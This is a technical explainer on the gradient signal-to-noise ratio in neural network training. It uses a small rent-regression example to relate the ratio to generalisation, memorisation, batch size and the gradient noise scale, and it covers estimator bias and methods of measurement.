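# Gradient signal-to-noise ratio in neural network training: definition, change over training, and links to generalisation, learning rate and batch size

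## Background: gradients, batches and generalisation

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR), measured during training, compares the average of a parameter's gradients across individual training examples with the spread of those gradients. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* that networks with a large GSNR during training do better on data outside the training set. Other researchers have used this ratio or similar measures to choose the learning rate, which scales each update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each update. A model with two parameters is enough to show most of the underlying ideas.

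### A line through six flats

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses a straight line, y = wx + b, to predict the monthly rent y of six flats near Beihang University from their floor area x. Here w and b are the model's parameters, the numbers that can change during fitting. A neural network also has parameters, but more of them. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights and biases are the parameters. The network used for teaching in *Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) has 23 parameters, while large language models have billions.

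The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For one flat, it is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual rent (the half simplifies the algebra). For a set of flats, it is the average of these losses. Measuring area in tens of square metres and rent in thousands of yuan keeps the numbers small. With w = 0 and b = 0, the line predicts a rent of zero for every flat, and the loss over the six flats is 13.58.

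The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter while the others are held fixed. For a single flat, the rate is (wx + b − y) · x for w and (wx + b − y) for b, and this pair is the flat's per-example gradient. The loss over all six flats is an average, so its gradient is the average of the six per-example gradients. At w = 0 and b = 0, it is −31.29 for w and −5.10 for b. The minus signs mean that a small increase in either parameter lowers the loss. For example, raising w by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.31.

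Gradient descent uses this to improve the parameters step by step. Each update moves every parameter a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − η · (gradient for w)

b ← b − η · (gradient for b)

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the first update takes w to 0.313 and b to 0.051, and the loss drops from 13.58 to 5.40. With η = 0.1, the update has the same direction but is ten times as long. It takes w to 3.13, which is far too large, and the loss rises to about 100. The gradient describes the slope only close to the current parameters, so a step that is too long can overshoot and increase the loss.

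For a straight line, a formula gives the best parameters directly. Here they are w = 0.826 (about 83 yuan a month for each extra square metre) and b = 0.228. Neural networks have no such formula, so training one means computing the gradient by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus, then updating the parameters, and repeating this a very large number of times.

### Examples that disagree

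The average does not show how much the gradient varies between examples. The table gives the per-example gradient for w, first at the starting point and then at the best-fitting line.

| Area (m²) | Rent (yuan) | Gradient for w at w = 0, b = 0 | Gradient for w at the best line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78 | 6,600 | −51.48 | 0.54 |
| 71 | 6,500 | −46.15 | −2.91 |
| 60 | 4,900 | −29.40 | 1.70 |
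| 48 | 4,500 | −21.60 | −1.48 |
| 52 | 3,800 | −19.76 | 3.75 |
| 45 | 4,300 | −19.35 | −1.60 |
| Mean | | −31.29 | 0.00 |
| Variance | | 166.9 | 5.08 |

The mean of a parameter's gradient is its ordinary average across examples, and the variance is the average squared distance of the per-example gradients from that mean. At the start all six gradients are negative, so a larger w would improve the prediction for every flat, and the gradients differ only in size. The best line is the one where the mean gradient is zero, but none of the individual gradients is zero there. A smaller w would suit the 52-square-metre flat, which is cheap for its size, and a larger w would suit the 71-square-metre flat, which is expensive for its size. No choice of w and b removes this disagreement between examples.

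Disagreement matters because training rarely uses all the examples for each update. Averaging the gradients over a large training set takes a lot of computation, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), averages them over a small random subset, called a minibatch, for each update. With n = 50,000 training examples and B = 128 examples per minibatch, one pass through the training set, called an epoch, contains about 390 updates, where full-batch gradient descent would make one. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, explain why this reduces computation using a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient then takes ten times as much computation and comes out exactly the same. Real data contain no exact copies on that scale, but they contain a lot of near-repetition.

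Minibatch gradients are noisy. Suppose the parameters already give the best-fitting line, so the full gradient is zero. If the minibatch contains the flats of 71 and 48 square metres, their average gradient for w is −2.19 and the update raises w. If it contains the flats of 60 and 52 square metres, the average is +2.72 and the update lowers w. Both changes come entirely from sampling error. Larger minibatches reduce this error. If the B examples are drawn independently, the variance of their average gradient is the per-example variance divided by B. With two flats, the variance falls from 5.08 to 2.54. Making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples.

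Bottou and colleagues use a simple illustration, which they credit to Bertsekas, to explain why SGD often improves the loss quickly at first and then slows drastically after an epoch or two. A model has one parameter, and each of many training examples has its own ideal value for it. These values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the best compromise is 0. If the parameter starts far to the left of −1, every example gives a step to the right. Once the parameter is inside the interval, which they call the "region of confusion", a randomly drawn example may well move it away from 0. One remedy is to shrink the learning rate as training goes on.

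Plain SGD also applies a single learning rate to every parameter, which is awkward when gradients differ in size as much as those for w and b do. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) adjusts the step for each parameter separately by keeping two running averages, m of the parameter's recent gradients and v of their squares. When a new minibatch gradient g arrives, Adam at its default settings replaces m by 0.9m + 0.1g and v by 0.999v + 0.001g², so old gradients fade out. Both averages start at zero and are too small for the first steps, so Adam corrects them by dividing by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. It then subtracts from the parameter η times the corrected m divided by the square root of the corrected v, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. On the first step from w = 0 and b = 0, the corrected averages are g and g², so w and b each move by η, which is 0.001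 by default, although the gradient for w is six times as large as the gradient for b. Because v averages the squares without subtracting a mean, it is not a variance. Adam and its variant AdamW remain in wide use, though some recent large models use them only in part. DeepSeek trains most of its V4 language model with Muon, a newer method that works on whole weight matrices, and keeps AdamW for components such as the embeddings and the normalisation weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

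### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

A rent model is meant to predict rents for flats that are not on the list, and the loss on the list can be a poor guide to how well it does this. The usual check is to keep some examples out of training. The training loss is the average loss on the examples used in training, the test loss is the average loss on the examples kept out, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

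A line fitted to only two flats passes through both points, so its training loss is exactly zero. If the flats are those of 48 and 52 square metres, the line slopes downwards because the smaller flat has the higher rent, and it predicts a rent of −750 yuan for the 78-square-metre flat. Its test loss on the other four flats is 12.1, so the gap is also 12.1. A line fitted to the flats of 45 and 78 square metres also has zero training loss, but its test loss is only 0.17.

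With six flats, most sets of rents would not lie close to any straight line, so a line that fits all six closely is some evidence of a real relation between area and rent. Classical learning theory formalises this idea using the capacity of a family of models, which is roughly how many examples the family can fit whatever their labels. It guarantees a small generalisation gap when capacity is small compared with n. When a family can fit any labels, a good fit is no evidence of a real relation and the guarantee no longer applies.

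### Networks that memorise

Neural networks turn out to be in that last position. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the same networks again with the same settings. After that change nothing connects a picture with its label, and the only way to fit the training set is to memorise it. The networks did so. These are the results without any of the usual devices against overfitting:

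| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, real / random labels | Test accuracy, real / random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 100% | 85.75% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 100% | 52.39% / 10.48% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

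The network in the first row gets 86% of new pictures right after training on real labels. Trained the same way, it can also reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, so its perfect training score on the real labels does not explain why it does well on new pictures.

Gradient descent is not confined to a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent, so such a limit cannot explain why networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that if the reachable subset were simple, classical theory would guarantee a small gap between training and test error even on random labels. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. Regularisation is not the main explanation either. Inception scored 89.05% on the test set with random cropping of the images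 and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and still scored 85.75% without either. None of this contradicts the classical theorems, whose conditions do not hold here. Their guarantee covers every possible set of labels, so it can fail to apply even when the labels that actually occur are easy to learn.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same set of random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew increasingly confident while disagreeing with one another, and accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. The networks did not memorise each image separately, since they needed fewer epochs to reach 95% training accuracy as the training set grew, even with random labels.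 Attri and Guth do not know why, and suggest looking at whether the gradients of different examples align.

Researchers disagree about how deep this puzzle is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave in the same way. A degree-150 polynomial, with a penalty that grows with the power of x, fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise. Wilson argues that a model can be arbitrarily flexible as long as it is biased towards simple solutions. This is supported by old theorems that bound the test error by the training error plus a term that is small if the fitted model had a high weight in some ranking fixed before seeing the data. Such bounds are now informative even for networks with millions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this type of explanation because what counts as simple depends on the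 language used to describe the model, and they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity, in this sense, to generalisation. Wilson is right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. But the bound holds for any ranking and is useful only when training ends at a highly ranked model, which leaves open why gradient descent ends at such models on real photographs.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that networks generalise because of how the gradients of individual examples combine in each update. Similar examples tend to have similar gradients, which reinforce one another in the average, so the largest parameter changes are those that lower the loss on many examples together. A change that helps with many training pictures of ships will probably help with a new one. Under random labels, two nearly identical ships may be labelled "frog" and "truck".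 Their gradients then no longer reinforce each other in the same way, and the network has to fit them through changes that help with few other pictures. If this explanation is right, the difference between learning and memorising should show up during training in how the per-example gradients are spread around their mean.

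## What the ratio is and what it is not

Liu and colleagues measure that spread separately for each parameter. Write gᵢⱼ for the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to parameter j. Over all the examples that the data source could produce, gᵢⱼ has a mean, mⱼ, and a variance, ρⱼ². The GSNR of parameter j is the squared mean divided by the variance:

rⱼ = mⱼ² / ρⱼ²

Researchers cannot collect every possible example, so they estimate the gradient's mean and variance from a finite sample, which introduces estimation error.

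Suppose four examples have gradients 2, 1, 3 and 2 for some parameter. The mean is 2, the variance is 0.5, and the GSNR is 4 / 0.5 = 8. All four gradients are positive, so lowering the parameter a little reduces the loss on every example. Now suppose the gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −2. The mean is 0.5, the variance is 4.25, and the GSNR is 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06. Lowering the parameter a little now reduces the loss on two examples and increases it on the other two. The squared gradients add up to 18 in both cases, so the two sets have the same overall size and differ only in how consistent the gradients are across examples.

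The GSNR is zero when the gradients cancel exactly, and it has no upper limit. If a parameter's gradients follow a normal distribution, a GSNR of 1 means that about 84% of examples have a gradient of the same sign as the mean. At a GSNR of 0.01, about 54% do.

In the rent model, the GSNR at w = 0 and b = 0 is 5.9 for w and 22.5 for b. At the best-fitting line, both GSNRs are zero because the mean gradients are zero. The six flats are the same in both cases, so the GSNR depends on both the data and the current parameters, and it changes as training changes the parameters.

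### Rescaling, rotating and averaging

Multiplying the loss by 10 turns the gradients 2, 1, 3, 2 into 20, 10, 30, 20. The mean becomes 20 and the variance 50, but the GSNR is still 8 because the squared mean and the variance both grow by a factor of 100. Changing the units of one parameter doesn't change its GSNR either. If the rent model measured area in square metres instead of tens of square metres, the gradients for w would be ten times as large at the starting point, and its GSNR would still be 5.9. A high GSNR therefore does not imply a large gradient. A parameter whose gradients are all around a billionth can have a GSNR of 8 and contribute almost nothing to learning.

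Rotating the parameters changes the GSNR, even though the model can still represent exactly the same functions and plain gradient descent still follows the same path through them. For example, if four examples give two parameters the gradients (3, 2), (1, 2), (3, −2) and (1, −2), the first parameter's gradient has mean 2 and variance 1, so its GSNR is 4. The second parameter's gradient has mean 0 and variance 4, so its GSNR is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces these parameters with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Each new parameter's gradient has a squared mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5, so both GSNRs are 0.8, and the average over the two parameters drops from 2 to 0.8.

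The GSNR of an individual weight depends partly on the coordinates the programmer chose for the network's parameters. This is a defect mainly for plain gradient descent, which takes the same path when those coordinates are rotated. It is less of a defect for Adam, because its separate step sizes make its path depend on the coordinates too.

Averaging B independently drawn examples divides the variance by B, so the ratio becomes B times as large. With the gradients 3, −1, 2, −2, a minibatch needs 17 examples before the ratio of its average reaches 1. If batches are drawn without replacement from a small data set, the variance falls faster and reaches zero when the batch contains the whole set. A published value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it refers to single examples or to minibatches.

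### One number for a whole network

A network has millions of GSNRs, and researchers summarise them in two ways that can disagree badly. Liu and colleagues plot the average GSNR, the plain mean of rⱼ over all parameters. The pooled ratio adds up the squared means of all parameters and divides the total by the sum of all the variances:

pooled ratio = Σ mⱼ² / Σ ρⱼ²

Consider a network with two parameters:

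| | Mean gradient | Variance | GSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter 2 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 100 |

The average GSNR is 50.5, while the pooled ratio is 1.000001 / 1.00000001, or about 1. The pooled ratio is also an average of the GSNRs, but it weights each parameter by its share of the total variance, and parameter 2 has a hundred-millionth of that variance.

For plain gradient descent, the pooled ratio is the better summary here. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared mean gradients, and parameter 2 contributes one millionth of that sum. An average GSNR of 50.5 would suggest that the examples agree strongly, even though almost all the learning happens in a parameter with a GSNR of 1.

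A weakness of the pooled ratio is that it depends on the units of individual parameters. In the rent model at the starting point it is 6.0, close to the GSNR of w, because the gradients for w are much larger than those for b. If area were in thousands of square metres, the gradients for w would be tiny and the pooled ratio would be 22.2, close to the GSNR of b. The average GSNR would be 14.2 with either unit, but unlike the pooled ratio it changes under a rotation.

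Papers use the name GSNR for both ratios. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which concerns models that must work on kinds of data absent from training, uses it for rⱼ. Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021), in *COCKPIT*, include the mean GSNR among the quantities their debugging tool for neural networks can track. But Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, use the name for a pooled ratio computed for whole minibatch updates. They study a small network that learns how much weight each training example should get. Its ratio is about a tenth of that of the image classifier trained on those examples, and they address this with a larger batch, which increases the ratio by reducing the noise in each update.

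The pooled ratio also appears upside down. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define the simple form of the gradient noise scale as

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the vector of mean gradients, and |G|² is the sum of the squared means. Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of each parameter's gradient. The noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is therefore exactly 1 divided by the pooled ratio.

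The noise scale, B_simple, can be read as a number of examples, because a minibatch of B examples has a pooled ratio of B / B_simple. Signal and noise are equal when B equals the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues measured an average noise scale of about 2,000 images over a training run for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The gradient from a single image therefore has a ratio of 0.0005 and is almost entirely noise, and even a minibatch of 128 has a pooled ratio of only 0.064. For language models, the noise scale is usually counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), so those values are not comparable with counts of images or whole texts. Noise scales are mainly used to choose a batch size.

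The formula is called "simple" because a fuller version gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. The two agree when the curvature is the same in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues also warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. As in the two-parameter network, one number for the whole network is a poor guide to a parameter that contributes little to the totals.

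The noise scale is a noise-to-signal ratio, so a larger value means less agreement between examples. People often confuse the direction. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a data set of noise-scale measurements from more than 400 training runs, uses the same formula, but describes it as measuring the signal-to-noise ratio in the abstract and, more accurately, as noise-to-signal in the derivation.

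### Coherence, diversity, stiffness and confusion

Around the same time, several groups proposed other measures of how well per-example gradients agree. The table gives the value of each measure for the two sets of four gradients above.

| Measure | Gradients 2, 1, 3, 2 | Gradients 3, −1, 2, −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSNR | 8 | 0.06 |
| Noise scale, in examples | 0.125 | 17 |
| Coherence, α | 0.89 | 0.06 |
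| Gradient diversity | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Stiffness | 1 | −0.33 |
| Gradient confusion bound | 0 | 6 |

The noise scale, coherence and gradient diversity carry the same information as the pooled ratio in different units. Stiffness and gradient confusion do not.

Coherence comes from Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, who wanted a number to go with the coherent-gradients account of generalisation. A small gradient step, shared by all examples, lowers the average loss by a certain amount. If each example could instead take its own step down its own gradient, the average loss would fall further. Coherence, α, is the shared fall divided by this idealised one. It equals the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the average squared length of the per-example gradients, so if s is the pooled ratio,

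α = s / (1 + s)

Coherence, α, ranges from 0, when the gradients cancel, to 1, when they are identical. Small values of α nearly equal the pooled ratio, s. For example, s = 0.0005 gives α = 0.0004998. Chatterjee and Zielinski multiply α by the number of examples in the sample, m, and interpret the result as the number of examples that a given example helps, including itself. If the gradients are mutually orthogonal, each example helps only itself and mα is 1.

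They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In their "real" data set, each example has one input of its own, and a sixth input is useful for all four. Up to a common factor, the gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and so on. Coherence is 5/8, and each example helps 2.5 examples, because it helps itself fully and the three others by half. In their "random" data set, the shared input is missing, coherence is 1/4, and each example helps only itself.

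The GSNR works badly on the "real" data set. Each of the first four weights has a GSNR of 1/3. The fifth has a gradient of zero on every example, so its GSNR is 0/0. The sixth has the same gradient on every example, so its variance is zero and its GSNR is infinite. A program can avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the variance, but then the average GSNR depends mostly on the choice of constant. The pooled ratio is 5/3 and needs no added constant. In real networks the variance is rarely exactly zero, but it may well be nearly zero for some parameters.

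Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, approached the same quantity by asking how many examples several machines can usefully process at once. Their gradient diversity is the sum of the squared lengths of the n per-example gradients, divided by the squared length of their sum. As *GIFT* (2026) sets out, it is 1/n when all gradients are identical and 1 when they are mutually perpendicular. It exceeds 1 when the gradients conflict on balance. Yin and colleagues show that minibatches use examples about as efficiently as single-example SGD up to a batch size of n times the gradient diversity. That product equals 1/α, which is 1 plus the noise scale. For the gradients 3, −1, 2, −2, it is 4 × 4.5 = 18, so the noise scale is 17.

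Because of this identity, a finding about one of these measures applies to the others. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) reports that, in experiments that varied the size of a network's starting weights, gradient diversity did not correlate with generalisation, but a measure of alignment between examples of the same class did. The pooled ratio over the same examples would presumably have done no better than gradient diversity, since for a fixed n it is a function of gradient diversity. These results are a reason to doubt that any single number for all examples captures the agreement that matters, at least in classification.

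Stiffness, from Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) in *Stiffness*, measures whether a small step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on a different one. To first order, this depends on the dot product of the two gradients. One version of stiffness averages the sign of this product over pairs of different examples, and the other averages the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a single parameter the two versions are equal. Neither depends on the gradients' lengths, which is the main difference from the GSNR. For the gradients 100, 1, 1 and 1, stiffness is 1, the maximum, while the GSNR is 0.36 because one example supplies nearly all of the mean. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that discarding length gives too much importance to examples that the network has already fitted, whose gradients are close to zero. Stiffness also requires comparing every pair of examples,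 so the computation grows with the square of the sample size, whereas the mean and variance need only running totals.

Gradient confusion depends on the pair of gradients that conflict most. In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) say that a set of examples has confusion bound η if no two of its gradients have a dot product below −η. For the gradients 3, −1, 2 and −2, the lowest product is 3 × −2 = −6, so the bound is 6. Multiplying the loss by 10 would raise it to 600. In their experiments they instead track the smallest cosine between gradients, which does not change with the scale of the loss. They study the speed of training, and prove that SGD with a constant learning rate quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum, and that this neighbourhood is smaller when the bound is lower.

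Low confusion is compatible with a very low GSNR. In the "random" data set of Chatterjee and Zielinski, all gradients are perpendicular, so the confusion bound is 0, the best possible value. SGD can then fit each example without disturbing the others, but this is pure memorisation, since fitting four examples does not help with a fifth. For m perpendicular gradients of equal length, the pooled ratio is 1/(m − 1), which goes to zero as the sample grows. An absence of conflict between examples can make training fast, but the coherent-gradients account of generalisation requires their gradients to agree. The pooled ratio and coherence detect this agreement, while the confusion bound does not.

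### Other sources of noise

So far the noise has come from the choice of examples, but in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does, much of the noise comes from the model's own random choices. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) fix a single prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and let a language model sample N answers. A program marks each answer right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). Each answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. The mean of these N terms is the policy gradient estimate, and the ratio is the squared length of the estimate's expected value divided by its total variance. This is the same formula as the pooled ratio, but the prompt stays fixed and the variance is across possible sets of answers.

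A model with one parameter shows how this ratio behaves. Let the model answer correctly with probability p, where p is the logistic function of the parameter, and subtract the exact pass rate p from each reward. A right answer then contributes (1 − p)² and a wrong one p². The mean is p(1 − p), and for one sampled answer the ratio works out as

p(1 − p) / (1 − 2p)²

The ratio is 0.14 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. When the model almost always fails, nearly every sampled answer gives an update close to zero, and a rare success gives a large one. Zhang and colleagues state a general theorem that the ratio is less than 4Np(1 − p) for pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4. The one-parameter model satisfies this bound. The general theorem needs more caution because, according to a September 2025 notice on the preprint, an issue is under investigation and results may change. The definition of the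 ratio does not depend on the theorem.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, divides the length of the mean gradient by the standard deviation, which gives the square root of the ratio in SPEED-RL. This version grows with the square root of the number of samples. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a GSNR of 0.01, so a reader who mistakes it for a GSNR will overestimate a weak signal.

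Gradient variance can also come from random choices within the network. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a random code, whose distribution depends on the image, and then reconstructs the image from the code. The same image gives a different gradient each time the network samples a new code, so some variance would remain even if every training example were identical. McCandlish and colleagues compared such a network with an ordinary autoencoder of the same architecture on photographs of house numbers. The average noise scale was about 10 images with random codes and 2 without. According to Du and colleagues, Rainforth and others (2018) had already analysed how the signal-to-noise ratio changes as the number of sampled codes per image increases, separately for the compressing and reconstructing halves of the network.

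A different quantity, which does not involve gradients, is also called the signal-to-noise ratio. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study artificial data in which each input has two parts. One is a fixed vector μ, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label, and the other is random noise of strength σ in d dimensions. Their ratio is |μ| / (σ√d), the length of the useful part relative to the typical length of the noise. They prove that when this ratio is low enough, ordinary gradient descent fits the training set but gets at least 24% of new examples wrong, while gradient descent that randomly flips a few labels at each step gets almost none wrong.

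Huang and colleagues' ratio depends only on the data, not on the model trained on them. The GSNR of w in the rent model, however, fell from 5.9 to 0 with the same six flats as data. Noisy data may well lead to noisy gradients, but one cannot calculate either ratio from the other.

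## How the ratio is measured

Ordinary training software does not produce a separate gradient for each example. Backpropagation processes a whole minibatch at once and sums the gradients along the way, so only their average is available at the end. Measuring the GSNR or the pooled ratio also requires the spread of the gradients across examples. Methods for recovering this spread differ in how much computation they need and how much noise they wrongly count as signal.

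### One gradient per example

The direct method stores a separate gradient for every example, then computes the mean and variance for each parameter. Its main drawback is memory use. Schneider and colleagues, whose debugging tool Cockpit works with per-example gradients, report that the parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 895,210 parameters occupy 3.41 MB, while the gradients of 128 examples occupy 437 MB. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, 128 gradients at the same precision would fill about 614 GB.

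Cockpit lowers the peak by summarising each layer's gradients as soon as backpropagation produces them and then freeing the memory. This works well for the GSNR, which needs only the sum of the gradients and the sum of their squares for each parameter. The size of the reduction depends on the network. In this classifier, one layer holds 589,824 of the parameters, so the peak falls only to 288 MB. Time is a smaller problem, since on the same classifier, instruments that need only per-example gradients made a training step at most about 25% longer, and measuring once per epoch added almost nothing.

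Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, leaves the gradient of a single example without a definite meaning, because it makes the loss on that example depend on the other examples in the minibatch. It rescales each activation (a number passed between layers) using that activation's mean and standard deviation over the minibatch. Suppose a minibatch has two examples, and the first has activation 1. If the second has activation 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the first example's rescaled activation is −1. If the second has activation −1 instead, the first example's rescaled activation is +1. To run Cockpit on ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Schneider and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation layers with layers that return their input unchanged. Liu and colleagues kept batch normalisation in their CIFAR-10 network because training barely converged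 without it. Layer normalisation, which most language models use, rescales the activations within one example, so per-example gradients remain well defined.

### Noise that looks like signal

The obvious estimate of the GSNR puts the sample mean and sample variance into the definition. It is too high on average, sometimes by a large factor. Let ḡ be the average of n independent per-example gradients for one parameter, with true mean m and true variance ρ². The average of any squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and the variance of ḡ is ρ²/n. Over many possible samples, then,

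average of ḡ² = m² + ρ²/n

Dividing by ρ² gives roughly r + 1/n, where r is the true GSNR. For a parameter with no signal, the estimate is therefore about 1/n, which is 0.008 for n = 128. Averaging over millions of parameters does not remove this bias, because the squared errors are never negative and so cannot cancel. The pooled ratio is also too high by about 1/n.

The floor matters because the true ratio is often far below it. McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale of 2,000 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier corresponds to a pooled ratio of 0.0005. An uncorrected estimate from one minibatch of 128 images would be about 0.0083, and the floor would account for 94% of it. With all 50,000 training images, the floor is 0.00002.

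Statisticians have a standard tool for deciding whether a sample mean differs from zero, and it is nearly the same quantity. The one-sample t-statistic is the sample mean divided by its standard error:

t = ḡ / (s / √n)

Here s² is the sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator. Squaring gives t² = n · ḡ²/s², which is n times the estimated GSNR. (If the variance has n in the denominator, as in the earlier examples, the factor is n − 1.)

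For the gradients 2, 1, 3, 2, t is 4.9. With four examples, a parameter with no signal would have a t beyond ±3.18 only 5% of the time if its gradients were normally distributed, so this is fair evidence of a signal. For 3, −1, 2, −2, t is 0.42, which is no evidence of one. With n = 128, 5% of parameters with no signal have an estimated GSNR above 0.031. A map of a network's high-GSNR parameters made from one minibatch will therefore include many whose estimates are high only by chance.

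Subtracting s²/n from ḡ² removes the bias in the signal, so the corrected GSNR is ḡ²/s² − 1/n. For the values 2, 1, 3 and 2, the correction lowers the estimate from 6 to 5.75. For 3, −1, 2 and −2, it lowers the estimate from 0.04 to −0.21. A true GSNR cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero must sometimes fall below zero. Rounding the negative values up to zero would bring the bias back.

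All this assumes that the examples had no influence on the parameters. In the rent model at the best-fitting line, both GSNRs are exactly zero, although 1/n is 1/6, because fitting w and b to the six examples makes their gradients cancel. Cockpit includes an early-stopping rule from Mahsereci and others (2017). Apart from its sign and a constant, the rule's formula is the average of t² over all parameters. When that average falls below 1, roughly its value for pure noise, the minibatch no longer gives evidence that the gradient on new data differs from zero, and further training risks overfitting.

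### Two batch sizes

Large models train on many processors at once, and this gives a cheaper way to measure the pooled ratio. In data-parallel training, each of N processors computes the average gradient of its own b examples. The software then averages these N gradients to get the gradient of all B = N·b examples, which it uses for the update. Let |G_b|² be the squared length of a local gradient, averaged over the processors, and |G_B|² the squared length of the global one. By the same reasoning as for ḡ², their expected values are

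|G_b|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/b

|G_B|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

These are two equations in two unknowns, the squared mean |G|² and the total variance tr(Σ). Solving them gives

tr(Σ) = (|G_b|² − |G_B|²) / (1/b − 1/B)

|G|² = (B·|G_B|² − b·|G_b|²) / (B − b)

The only extra work is recording the lengths of gradients that the processors already compute. The solution for |G|² has no noise floor, because the equations separate noise from signal. With b = 1, the two formulas give the same result as the direct method with the 1/n correction.

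This method is sensitive to noise because it calculates |G|² as a small difference between large numbers. Suppose a network with |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 2,000 is trained on four processors with 32 examples each. The expected squared length is 63.5 for a local gradient and 16.625 for the global one, so |G|² comes out as (128 × 16.625 − 32 × 63.5)/96 = (2,128 − 2,032)/96 = 1. If the global squared length is 1% too high by chance, the estimate is 22% too high.

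Researchers smooth |G|² and tr(Σ) separately over many steps with exponential running averages, as Adam does for gradients, and then divide tr(Σ) by |G|² to get the noise scale. Suppose two successive measurements of |G|² are 3 and −1, while tr(Σ) is 2,000 both times. Dividing first gives noise scales of 667 and −2,000, which average to −667. Averaging first gives |G|² = 1 and a noise scale of 2,000.

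Smoothing delays and flattens changes in the curve, including any rapid change in the gradient early in training. A running average that keeps a fraction 0.995 of its old value at each measurement effectively covers about the last 200 measurements, and one that keeps 0.95 covers about the last 20. Aach and colleagues use 0.995 for their image models and 0.95 for their language models.

Batch normalisation causes fewer problems when the ratio is measured from local-batch gradients, because a local batch has a well-defined gradient even when its individual examples do not. This gives a valid ratio for local batches of size b. Converting it to a single-example ratio is less reliable because the conversion assumes that the variance falls as 1/b.

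### Per-example lengths in transformers

The precision of the estimate depends on b. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, simulated gradients with a known noise scale of 1 and varied both batch sizes. For the same number of examples, a smaller b always gave a smaller standard error, while B made no difference. The best choice is therefore b = 1, which requires the length of each example's gradient. With b = 1, the estimate also does not depend on the number of processors, so it can be used when training on a single processor.

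Computing the length of a gradient takes much less work than computing the gradient itself. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix, and let y be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights contains every product of an entry of x and an entry of y, so its squared length is |x|² · |y|², which a program can compute without building the gradient matrix. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the four weight gradients are 3, 1, 6 and 2. Their squares add up to 50, which matches |x|² · |y|² = 5 × 10. Gray and colleagues credit this method to Goodfellow.

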